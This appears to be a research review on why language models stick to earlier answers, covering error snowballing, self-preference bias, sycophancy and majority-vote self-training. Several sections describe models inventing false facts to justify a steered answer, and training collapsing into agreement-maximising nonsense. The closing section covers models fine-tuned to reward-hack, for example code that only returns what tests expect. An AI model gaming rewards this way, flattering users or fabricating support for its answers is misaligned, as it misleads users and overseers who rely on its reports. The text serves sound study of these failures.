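Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They therefore don't commit to an answer early, which set off snowballing in the 2023 tests. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking mode in Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

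Two things may explain why earlier errors don't make models less accurate in thinking mode. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Thinking mode also removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which may let it approach each turn afresh. The model's reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers. Prompting a model to write out its steps didn't prevent the problem, as Gemma 3 models with worked steps in their history still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

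Reasoning helps less when the model is given a whole wrong solution to read. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect drafts, usually written by other models, and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of competition math problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
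| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two strongest models lost only 2 or 3 points, a difference too small to be certain with only 60 problems. The open models lost far more, including Qwen3, even though thinking had protected the Qwen3 family in the running-sum task. This is probably because a model in that task could ignore the old totals and add up the numbers again, while here the instructions made it study the mistaken argument.

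Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. Even when GPT-OSS-20B concluded that a draft was wrong, it did much worse than without one. The Nemotron models partly recovered in such cases and sometimes did better than they had with no draft. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that solutions written after a wrong draft resembled it more closely than solutions written without it did. A model can therefore reject an answer and still follow much of the reasoning that led to it.

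GPT-OSS-20B had similar trouble with its own work, becoming gradually less accurate as it repeatedly revised its previous answer. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved accuracy. An agreement reward would score this model's revisions higher as they converged, even if the answer they converged on was wrong.

Other results suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task and the model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on some benchmarks that reward step-by-step calculation. On LogiQA2, a logic test, they recovered less often. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims without reasoning and 25.7% with high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every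 effort level tested.

Long inputs can also make a reasoning model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context reduced the share of solutions in which models started extra checks, and made those checks less effective. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the model's reasoning improved the answers. The prompt helped more when the researchers first removed the extra context, even though the reasoning was identical.

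### Defending an answer or continuing a text

A model that supports its mistake with a false claim may be defending a position or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, just continuing the text so far. The snowballing tests don't distinguish between these explanations, because a factorisation is the natural next sentence after "No, 9677 is not a prime number" in either case.

The running-sum results favour text continuation as the explanation. A model that continues the pattern of its input should make more slips after a history full of them. A new arithmetic slip at turn 100 can't be a defence of a wrong total at turn 50, because it doesn't make that total look any better.

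Another way to test the explanations is to change who made the mistake. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. On spatial reasoning problems, the average accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% when the mistake appeared to be the model's own and by 39% when it came from the user. If the models were mainly defending their own answers, the first drop should have been clearly larger. But a user's suggestion can also trigger sycophancy, so different causes may have produced drops of similar size.

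Repetition made the damage worse, even when the model might never have made the mistake itself. Nam and colleagues picked wrong options at random and showed them to seven small models as their own earlier answers. After ten repetitions, the planted option accounted for at least 75% of each model's wrong answers on a set of hard science questions, compared with about 33% if the models had chosen among the three wrong options at random. The models again seem to have copied from the text. On controversial opinions, though, models switched to the opposite stance in 28% of responses when it appeared as their own and in 18% when the user supported it. Apparent authorship may therefore matter more for questions that have no answer to calculate.

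Similar problems arise when a false premise comes from the questioner. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text by asking about an object that isn't in the picture. Later questions refer to the object as "it" and then ask the model to reason about it. The models tended to stay consistent with the conversation rather than the image.

The visible text alone doesn't explain all the evidence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five small models that reasoned before answering. On most tasks, a simple probe of a model's internal activity could predict the final answer with high accuracy before the reasoning began. The probe was less accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most and the answer was more likely to emerge during the reasoning.

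Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. Some models invented facts to support that answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The text contained no earlier wrong answer, so models can also produce false support for an answer that exists only in their internal activity. But the researchers pushed at every word, which may have distorted the reasoning directly, and a model that reaches a wrong answer without being pushed may behave differently.

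An agreement reward could strengthen either process, but the remedies differ. If wrong text in the conversation causes later errors, removing or correcting it should help, as shorter histories and exact reminders did. If the wrong answer is already determined before the model writes anything, the model may give it again in a new conversation and then generate new reasons for it.

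## Do models favour an answer because it is their own?

A model that merely continues the text in front of it should build on anyone's mistake as readily as on its own. Choice-supportive bias, by contrast, favours only answers the model chose itself. An agreement reward would strengthen that bias directly. To detect it, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only whether the model can see it, or whose answer it appears to be.

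### The same question with and without the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues recorded a language model's answer, deleted it from the input and asked again. The method wouldn't work on people, who remember what they have just said, but a model has access to earlier turns only through the text in its input.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open model that Google released in March 2025. It answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the two option letters, rescaled to match how often it was right. In a second prompt, they repeated the question, either showed or hid the first answer, and asked for a final choice.

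The second prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 versions of every question.

The table shows how often the model changed its answer and how far its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the level that Bayes' rule gives.

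| Advice | Changes, answer hidden | Changes, answer shown | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |
| Average of all three | 32.5% | 13.1% | – | – |

(The 12% follows from the other rates.)

Without advice, the model had no new information after its first answer. When that answer was visible, the model never changed it and its confidence was 0.21 too high, whereas its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden.

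Gemma switched too readily when the adviser disagreed with it. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, so with two options, Bayes' rule implies that the model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. Advice that is right 50% of the time should therefore change nothing. Yet when the first answer was hidden, Gemma followed such advice more than half the time unless its own confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers with accuracies of 60% and 70%, the cut-offs were 0.92 and 0.96, whereas Bayes' rule would put them at 0.60 and 0.70.

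Disagreement moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreement moved it 1.095 times as far. When the first answer was visible, disagreement still had twice the effect it would have under Bayes' rule, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer. This fits Akke and colleagues' finding that models over-react to new experimental data.

The same model can therefore be too reluctant to change its answer in one situation and too willing in another. In Gemma, the two errors partly cancelled out, and final confidence was only 0.086 too high when the adviser disagreed and the first answer was visible. GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of its answers when it could see them and received no advice. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8%, and its confidence in its first answer ended up 0.25 too low. Making GPT-4o more or less willing to change its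 answers in general wouldn't fix both problems.

| Model | Changes after disagreement, answer hidden | Changes after disagreement, answer shown | Effect of seeing the answer, all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | −24.5 points |

GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, received harder latitude questions, which kept their accuracy near 78%. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, couldn't use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than disagreed (33.7%).

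The pattern extends beyond questions about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the two biases to Gemma 3 12B's responses to four-option factual questions. The fitted model closely predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on school mathematics problems.

### Copying, context or ownership

Gemma might have copied its visible answer regardless of the question. To check, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although some of these trials included advice that supported the wrong number. The question was also very easy, and copying may be more common when a model is unsure.

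Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in their input than to facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the input. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden. This bias is still large, but the paper is inconsistent about how it compares with the original one. The main text reports no significant difference in size, while a figure caption describes the new bias as significantly smaller.

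In the last of these experiments, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy, and the bias disappeared. Gemma gave a different answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that wasn't significant.

Gemma gave extra weight to its own answer and none to the other model's. An ideal reasoner would do the opposite, because another model's answer can add information, whereas Gemma's own answer comes from the same question and knowledge that Gemma still has.

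### What happens when a prompt says "your answer"

Other researchers have found similar effects in more models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. When the models were asked how likely their answers were to be right, their confidence estimates were up to 26% better calibrated if the answers were presented as the user's. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

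A model might favour its own answer because it recognises the work or because it is told the work is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by changing the label on identical material. Scores were 0.29 to 0.57 higher on each of four qualities when the label named the judging model as the source. The true source made almost no difference, with average scores of 4.92 and 4.91 under the "self" label, so the label accounted for the bias in that experiment.

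The same kind of label can also make a model abandon its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. When told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, all seven changed their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Models thus seem to give extra weight to whatever the prompt attributes to them, which makes them more likely to keep their current answer when it is labelled as their own and more likely to change it when the objection is.

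Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied ownership with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Eight models first rated each one on a seven-point scale. The researchers then picked a position the model hadn't favoured and presented it as the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted the model as committed if it gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

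Three of the models responded strongly to the supposed source:

| Model | Called its own | Called the user's | Called another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen-3.7-Max and Phi-4. These models committed to a position in 12% to 42% of cases when the prompt called it their own previous answer. That was 5 to 27 percentage points more often than when the prompt called it another AI's answer, compared with 31 to 74 points for the models in the table.

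Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, but release date alone doesn't explain it. OpenAI's models do fit that description, with the rate falling from about 90% for GPT-4o to 12% for GPT-5.4. But Phi-4, which they count as newer here, came out in December 2024, well before DeepSeek-V3.2, which they count as older.

Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 80.6% of the time when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was". The rate was 24.2% without "Note that", 13.3% without "your" and 10.8% without either. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to produce the effect, while neither phrase made much difference to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

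Because these dilemmas have no agreed right answer, adopting the planted position isn't doubling down. It may even be reasonable, since a model that learns it previously reached another view, without seeing why, has some reason to defer to that view. But a user could then change the model's position by inventing a previous answer.

Wang and Koch then tested whether models would keep the planted position when given an argument for their original view. Among cases where the model had adopted the position, seven models still preferred it 26% to 47% of the time, and Qwen-2.5 did so 86% of the time. They interpret this as models defending a commitment. But the second test was a separate call that repeated the planted claim, so the claim may have outweighed the argument again. Ownership also affected only whether GPT-4o adopted the position. Once it had, it kept the position about 24% of the time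 whether the prompt attributed it to the model, the user or another AI.

### When new facts arrive

An opinion from another speaker is often weak evidence, so these experiments can't show how a model treats facts that clearly change the right answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with conversations that reveal one fact at a time. If a model is told that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that block A is heavy, it should conclude that block A is on the table. If it then learns that block A is an exception, it should withdraw that conclusion. The test uses invented words so that models can't rely on facts they remember, and a program computes the right answer after every turn.

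The researchers report an anchoring rate, which is the share of questions whose right answer changed between the start and the end on which the model's final answer was wrong and the same as its first. One set of questions used general rules with exceptions, and another used properties that pass from a category to its members unless something blocks them.

| Model | Anchoring rate, rules with exceptions | Anchoring rate, categories |
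|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 39.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The rates vary widely, even for a single model. Thinking mode almost eliminated anchoring in Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, often stayed with an outdated answer about rules but rarely did so about categories. A general preference for its own answers should have been more evident in both tasks. The model may instead have failed to work out what the new facts implied. *DERELAB* can't distinguish between these explanations, because it has no condition that hides the earlier answers or attributes them to someone else.

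Sadhu and colleagues describe the results as confirmation bias because models handled supporting facts better than opposing ones. When GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" to a question about rules, it responded correctly to 97.0% of the facts that supported this answer and 3.5% of the facts that weakened it. But a model that always answered "yes" would show a similar gap, even if its earlier answer had no influence on its later ones.

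Asking the models how each fact affected the conclusion gives more direct evidence of doubling down. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the opposing facts as weakening the conclusion, but answered the main question correctly after only 20.3% of them. It often seemed to recognise a reason to revise its answer without revising it.

However, the models answered the main question before they labelled the fact. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling opposing facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. In the original order, these models may not have understood how the facts affected the answer when they answered the main question. GPT-5-mini wasn't one of the six, and its low anchoring rate means that it rarely ended with its first answer when that answer had become wrong.

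Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, in *ReviseQA*, likewise found that models often fail to stay logically consistent when a conversation adds or withdraws facts.

### When a model sees its own mistake again

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested four open models from 2025 and 2026, using mistakes the models had really made. Each model first answered difficult research questions without sources. The researchers then put the wrong answers back into the conversation as the model's earlier reply, worded either confidently ("The answer is …") or as an uncertain guess.

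The main experiment gave the models text to read but no search tools. Neutral passages were on topic but came from documents that weren't evidence for the answer. Partial evidence came from relevant documents that didn't state the right answer, while complete evidence included a passage that did. The table shows how often models repeated the mistake after a confident earlier reply. It leaves out responses without a clear answer, including those where the model declined to answer.

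| Evidence | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Neutral | 65.9% | 90.1% | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Partial | 37.1% | 75.8% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| Complete | 2.1% | 27.6% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The high rates without evidence aren't surprising, since the mistake was already the model's own best answer. Comparing responses to the same passages with and without the earlier reply is a fairer test of that reply's influence. Given neutral passages and no earlier reply, Gemma declined to answer 383 questions. When the researchers added its confident mistake, it repeated that mistake on 160 of them instead of declining.

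The models repeated the mistake less often after a hedged reply. With neutral passages, the four models together repeated it in 81.8% of clear answers after a confident reply, but in 58.6% after "My best guess is …, but I'm not sure." With partial evidence, the figures were 53.2% and 29.5%. A model that states its uncertainty may therefore make its mistakes easier to correct later.

When the evidence contained the right answer, seeing the mistake hardly affected three of the models, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. Across 523 questions, Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18. This is strong evidence that a visible mistake can make a model ignore or misuse good evidence, and that recent models differ greatly in how often this happens.

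This doesn't show that Nemotron favoured the mistake because the mistake was its own. When a user insisted on the same wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell further, to 40.3%. Gpt-oss's accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 82.4%, but the model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

The insistent user's wording differed from that of the earlier reply, so the researchers ran a separate experiment, with search tools, that used identical wording for both. Qwen3.5 adopted the mistake 7 percentage points more often when it came from the user than when it came from the model's own earlier turn, and Nemotron adopted it 7 points less often, so the average across the two models showed no difference. That average resembles Nam and colleagues' finding that planted mistakes did similar damage whichever name they appeared under. Ownership clearly affects confidence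 and some judgements, but its effect on factual answers is less consistent.

A model with search tools can also fail to correct a mistake for reasons unrelated to bias, so counting every uncorrected mistake as doubling down would hide other failures. When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the two models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts. In another test, Nemotron received the decisive passage at the start, yet in 19 of 51 attempts it searched until it reached its limit and then gave no answer.

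### Why would a model favour its own answer?

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, mainly because it vanished when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. They compare the bias with the results of an experiment in which people watched moving dots, chose between two possible directions and then estimated the exact direction. People's estimates shifted towards the direction they had chosen. One theory is that people commit to a choice and stop keeping track of the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps their later actions consistent. This may explain why the habit is useful to people, but not how a language model would acquire it.

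Another explanation is that the model uses its visible answer as a substitute for the evidence behind it. That would be sensible if the reasoning were no longer available, but Gemma had answered with only a letter and could process the same question again.

The explanation may fit reasoning models better. O1-preview reasons before it answers, but the second prompt contained only its final answer. Seeing that answer lowered its change-of-mind rate by 24.5 percentage points, the largest effect among the four models. This evidence comes from only one model, with 150 questions in each condition.

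Some chat systems create the same situation by dropping a model's private reasoning between turns. The model's input then includes its earlier answer, presumably given for a reason, but not the reason itself. Users in a forum discussion of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models from 2025, suggested that this is why these models defend their mistakes.

One participant illustrated the point by asking o4-mini to choose a secret object for a game of twenty questions. Summaries of its reasoning suggested that at each turn it used its earlier replies to work out what the object might be. The game ended with the Statue of Liberty, but when the participant replayed it with different questions from the eighth onwards, the object was the Golden Gate Bridge. This anecdote shows a model reconstructing its earlier choice to fit its visible replies, but it doesn't show that losing their earlier reasoning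 makes models defend errors.

Losing its earlier reasoning could also help a model correct itself, as Sinha and colleagues suggested for Qwen3 in thinking mode. The effect probably depends on whether the model can easily redo the work, since the old answer adds little when it can. Otherwise, trusting that answer may be the model's best option.

Wang and Koch suggest that models inherited the bias from people. Whether a view is their own often influences how people judge it, although ownership isn't evidence that the view is correct. Much human writing shows people defending what they said earlier, so a model trained to continue such text could learn to do the same without having any stake in being right. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues explored the parallel with people by adapting psychological tests of choice-supportive bias for 19 language models.

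Later training also affects how models treat their own answers, so human text can't be the whole explanation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to act as an assistant, makes the model's confidence less accurate. The chat format, which marks some text as the model's own, adds to the problem. Wang and Koch link the weaker effect in newer models to efforts to reduce sycophancy, but they didn't test that link. These experiments also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much of the bias remains in those models.

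Models may respond too strongly to disagreement for a different reason than they are stubborn, so the two problems may need different remedies. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences taught models to defer to others. But ordinary sycophancy should also make a model give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma gave agreement almost exactly the right weight.

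## What happened when models were trained for consistency

Researchers have mostly used majority-vote self-training to study what happens when training rewards models for agreeing with themselves. The model answers the same question many times in separate attempts, and a program takes the most common answer as a pseudo-label, meaning a model's own output used as the training target in place of a verified answer. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

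The model generates each attempt without the others in its context, so it has no earlier answer to stick to. But this reward, like a reward for agreeing with an earlier answer, doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

### How a vote settles on one answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 45%, and other answers in the remaining 15%. With enough attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote. Attempts that match it earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.45. Reinforcement learning makes the popular wrong answer more likely because its reward is 0.55 above the average, and makes the right answer less likely because its reward is 0.45 below. The wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin, and this continues until the model gives it every time, when agreement has risen from 45% to 100%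 and accuracy on the question has fallen from 40% to zero.

If the right answer had started at 45% and the wrong one at 40%, the same process would have raised accuracy to 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, also divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that this makes the penalty for disagreeing with the vote grow as agreement rises. When the vote is wrong, a right answer is therefore penalized most heavily when it is rare. If 45% of attempts agree with the vote, each of the others scores −0.90. If 95% agree, each of the others scores −4.36, while each attempt that agrees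 scores only 0.23.

Chance also matters, because real votes use a limited number of attempts. In a vote of 64, the right answer in the example would still win about a third of the time. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. In one simulated question with two close leading answers and eight attempts per vote, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. The researchers also trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters to answer ten-option questions with a single letter. The winner usually emerged early. On 1,792 questions, they kept training after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer ever overtook it.

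Hwang and colleagues could also forecast the winners before training began, more accurately than a simple statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. With such forecasts, a developer who has only a few verified answers could reserve them for questions that are still undecided.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from majority-vote training. They trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same test. Such training would gain little if it only taught a model to give its own majority answer to each question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

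| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

A general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained less, rising from an average of 26.8% to 35.0% on the four tests. Training on one test also improved accuracy on the others, so the models weren't merely settling on answers to the questions they had trained on.

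The gains are larger than the worked example would allow. If the model always converged on the answer that won its initial vote, accuracy would rise to 100% on questions where that vote was right and fall to zero on the rest. Final accuracy on MATH-500 would then be 66.4%, the share of questions where the initial vote was right, but the trained model reached 83.4%.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to all the questions in a batch changing the same parameters. In the models they measured, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question, and the rest came from other questions. They examined 76 mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base had voted for a wrong answer, and found that an update based on the whole batch would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

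Wilson and colleagues argue that right votes push the parameters in a shared direction, while wrong votes push in many unrelated directions and largely cancel out. With a hundred times as many questions, the shared push would be a hundred times as strong, but the sum of the unrelated pushes would be only about ten times as strong. They tested this by reversing some of the rewards in a correct set. Reversing 30% at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule, which marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, changed it.

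The 40% and 45% example therefore fits a question trained alone much better than one in a large, varied batch. It should still apply when many questions share a misconception. Wrong votes do some harm even in a good batch, since training with correct answers ended ahead in the researchers' own runs.

This cancellation might not happen with an agreement reward in conversation. A model can raise that reward on every question by learning the single habit of repeating its earlier answer. The mistakes from this habit would all push the parameters in the same direction, so a larger batch wouldn't remove them. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this; it is an inference from their explanation.

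### When training collapses

Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, then tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with correct answers.

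The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving. Training on the easier MATH set led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

In the worked example, the model settles on one answer per question. After this collapse, it writes almost random text and then gives nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns the full reward without requiring any mathematics, because all the attempts agree.

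A model's reasoning can also stay sensible even when its final answer is not. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps, correctly calculating that a chemistry problem required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then giving 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a physics problem and again answered 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models did about as well on other kinds of test after such a collapse as before it, perhaps because the damage is mostly to the final answer. The reward taught the model in the chemistry problem to disregard its own correct calculation, though this isn't doubling down, because the model had given no earlier answer.

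Rising agreement doesn't mean training is going well. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when Qwen2.5-7B trained on its own votes than when it trained on correct answers, but accuracy didn't improve to match.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. A developer can check accuracy on a small set of problems with verified answers and stop training when accuracy peaks. 1% of DAPO was enough for this check. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also kept accuracy rising through three passes. This worked even when they identified the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

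Training was also more stable when the pseudo-labels came from the original model and stayed fixed. The model then couldn't change the target by giving the same answer to everything. An agreement reward based on stored first answers has a fixed target too, so it might avoid this kind of collapse. But each wrong first answer would remain a target throughout training.

Zuo and colleagues may have avoided the problem because they trained on small tests. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem. Once all attempts agree, every reward equals the average, so the rewards stop changing the model.

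Later methods try to keep wrong majority answers from being reinforced. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the winning answer only when the vote is decisive. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another method detects when right answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets external tools overrule a popular answer, and *JURY-RL* uses proofs to decide whether the winning answer deserves the reward. Both bring back a grounded reward, so they help only where a computer can check the answers.

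### Rewarding a match with past verdicts

Majority voting compares answers that a model gives at about the same stage of training. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also rewarded agreement with answers from earlier stages. They trained models to judge which of two replies is better and to write a critique explaining the verdict. Developers use such judges to supply rewards when training other models.

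For each pair of replies, the model gives eight verdicts, each scored −1 if it favors reply A and +1 if it favors reply B. A program averages these scores and adds the average of the pseudo-labels that the pair received earlier in training. The new pseudo-label is B if the total is positive and A if it is negative. Each verdict then earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A total of zero produces no label and no reward.

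The earlier labels can outweigh the model's new verdicts. Suppose every earlier label for a pair was A, and seven of the eight new verdicts favour B. Counting B as +1 and A as −1, the new verdicts average +0.75 and the history averages −1, so the label stays at A and the seven verdicts for B each earn a reward of −1. Even eight verdicts for B would produce a tie. If B is the better reply, the reward penalises the model for correcting its mistake.

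The method nevertheless improved the judges. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9 before training, 71.7 after ordinary majority-vote training, 72.5 after reinforcement learning with human labels and 73.5 with ConsistRM. Removing the history lowered the score by about 3 points, more than removing any other part. Liang and colleagues say that the history makes the pseudo-labels more accurate, which is plausible when a model's early verdicts are mostly right, as they probably were. But the average scores don't measure how often the model corrected a wrong early verdict, so the training could have entrenched some mistakes while improving accuracy overall.

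ConsistRM also adds 0.1 to the reward for matching verdicts whose critiques most resemble the model's other critiques. With this bonus, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.2 on two benchmarks, compared with 66.7 without any bonus for critiques. When Liang and colleagues instead based the bonus on the model's confidence in individual tokens (words or parts of words), the average was about 65.4.

They attribute the drop to the model becoming overconfident in wrong tokens, which fits the worry about rewarding a model for certainty, but they didn't measure this overconfidence. Rewarding the critiques that least resembled the others lowered the average almost as far, to 65.8, so the drop alone doesn't show what caused it.

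### Training faulty models to be consistent

Accuracy isn't the only thing that consistency training can change. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters so that each had a particular fault. They then trained the models for consistency and measured whether the fault became more or less common. They used four faults:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that only returns the results its tests expect.
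- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading cue. The models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.
- Sycophancy developed from about 20 examples in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The test was whether the model would also confirm wrong answers.

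In five of the seven consistency methods, the model produced new answers to questions it hadn't trained on, and then trained on those answers.

| Method | Where the training answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The model writes three answers, and a program keeps the one the model found most probable per token. |
| Diverse decoding | A program generates three answers with different ways of picking words, and another model chooses one. |
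| Multi-view | The model answers normally, step by step and in a structured format. The normal answer counts if it agrees with at least one other. |
| Self-refinement | The model writes a draft and then an improved version. |
| Self-rewarding | The model answers, scores its answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the score attached. |

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with added text that tends to bias the model. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches the model to respond to the biased prompt as it responds to the plain one. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the model's internal activity more similar across the two prompts.

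The last three columns of the table give the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared, for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Runs | Runs that reduced the fault | Five answer-writing methods | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63.4% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 71.9% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
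| Spurious correlation | 173 | 49.7% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 24.7% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

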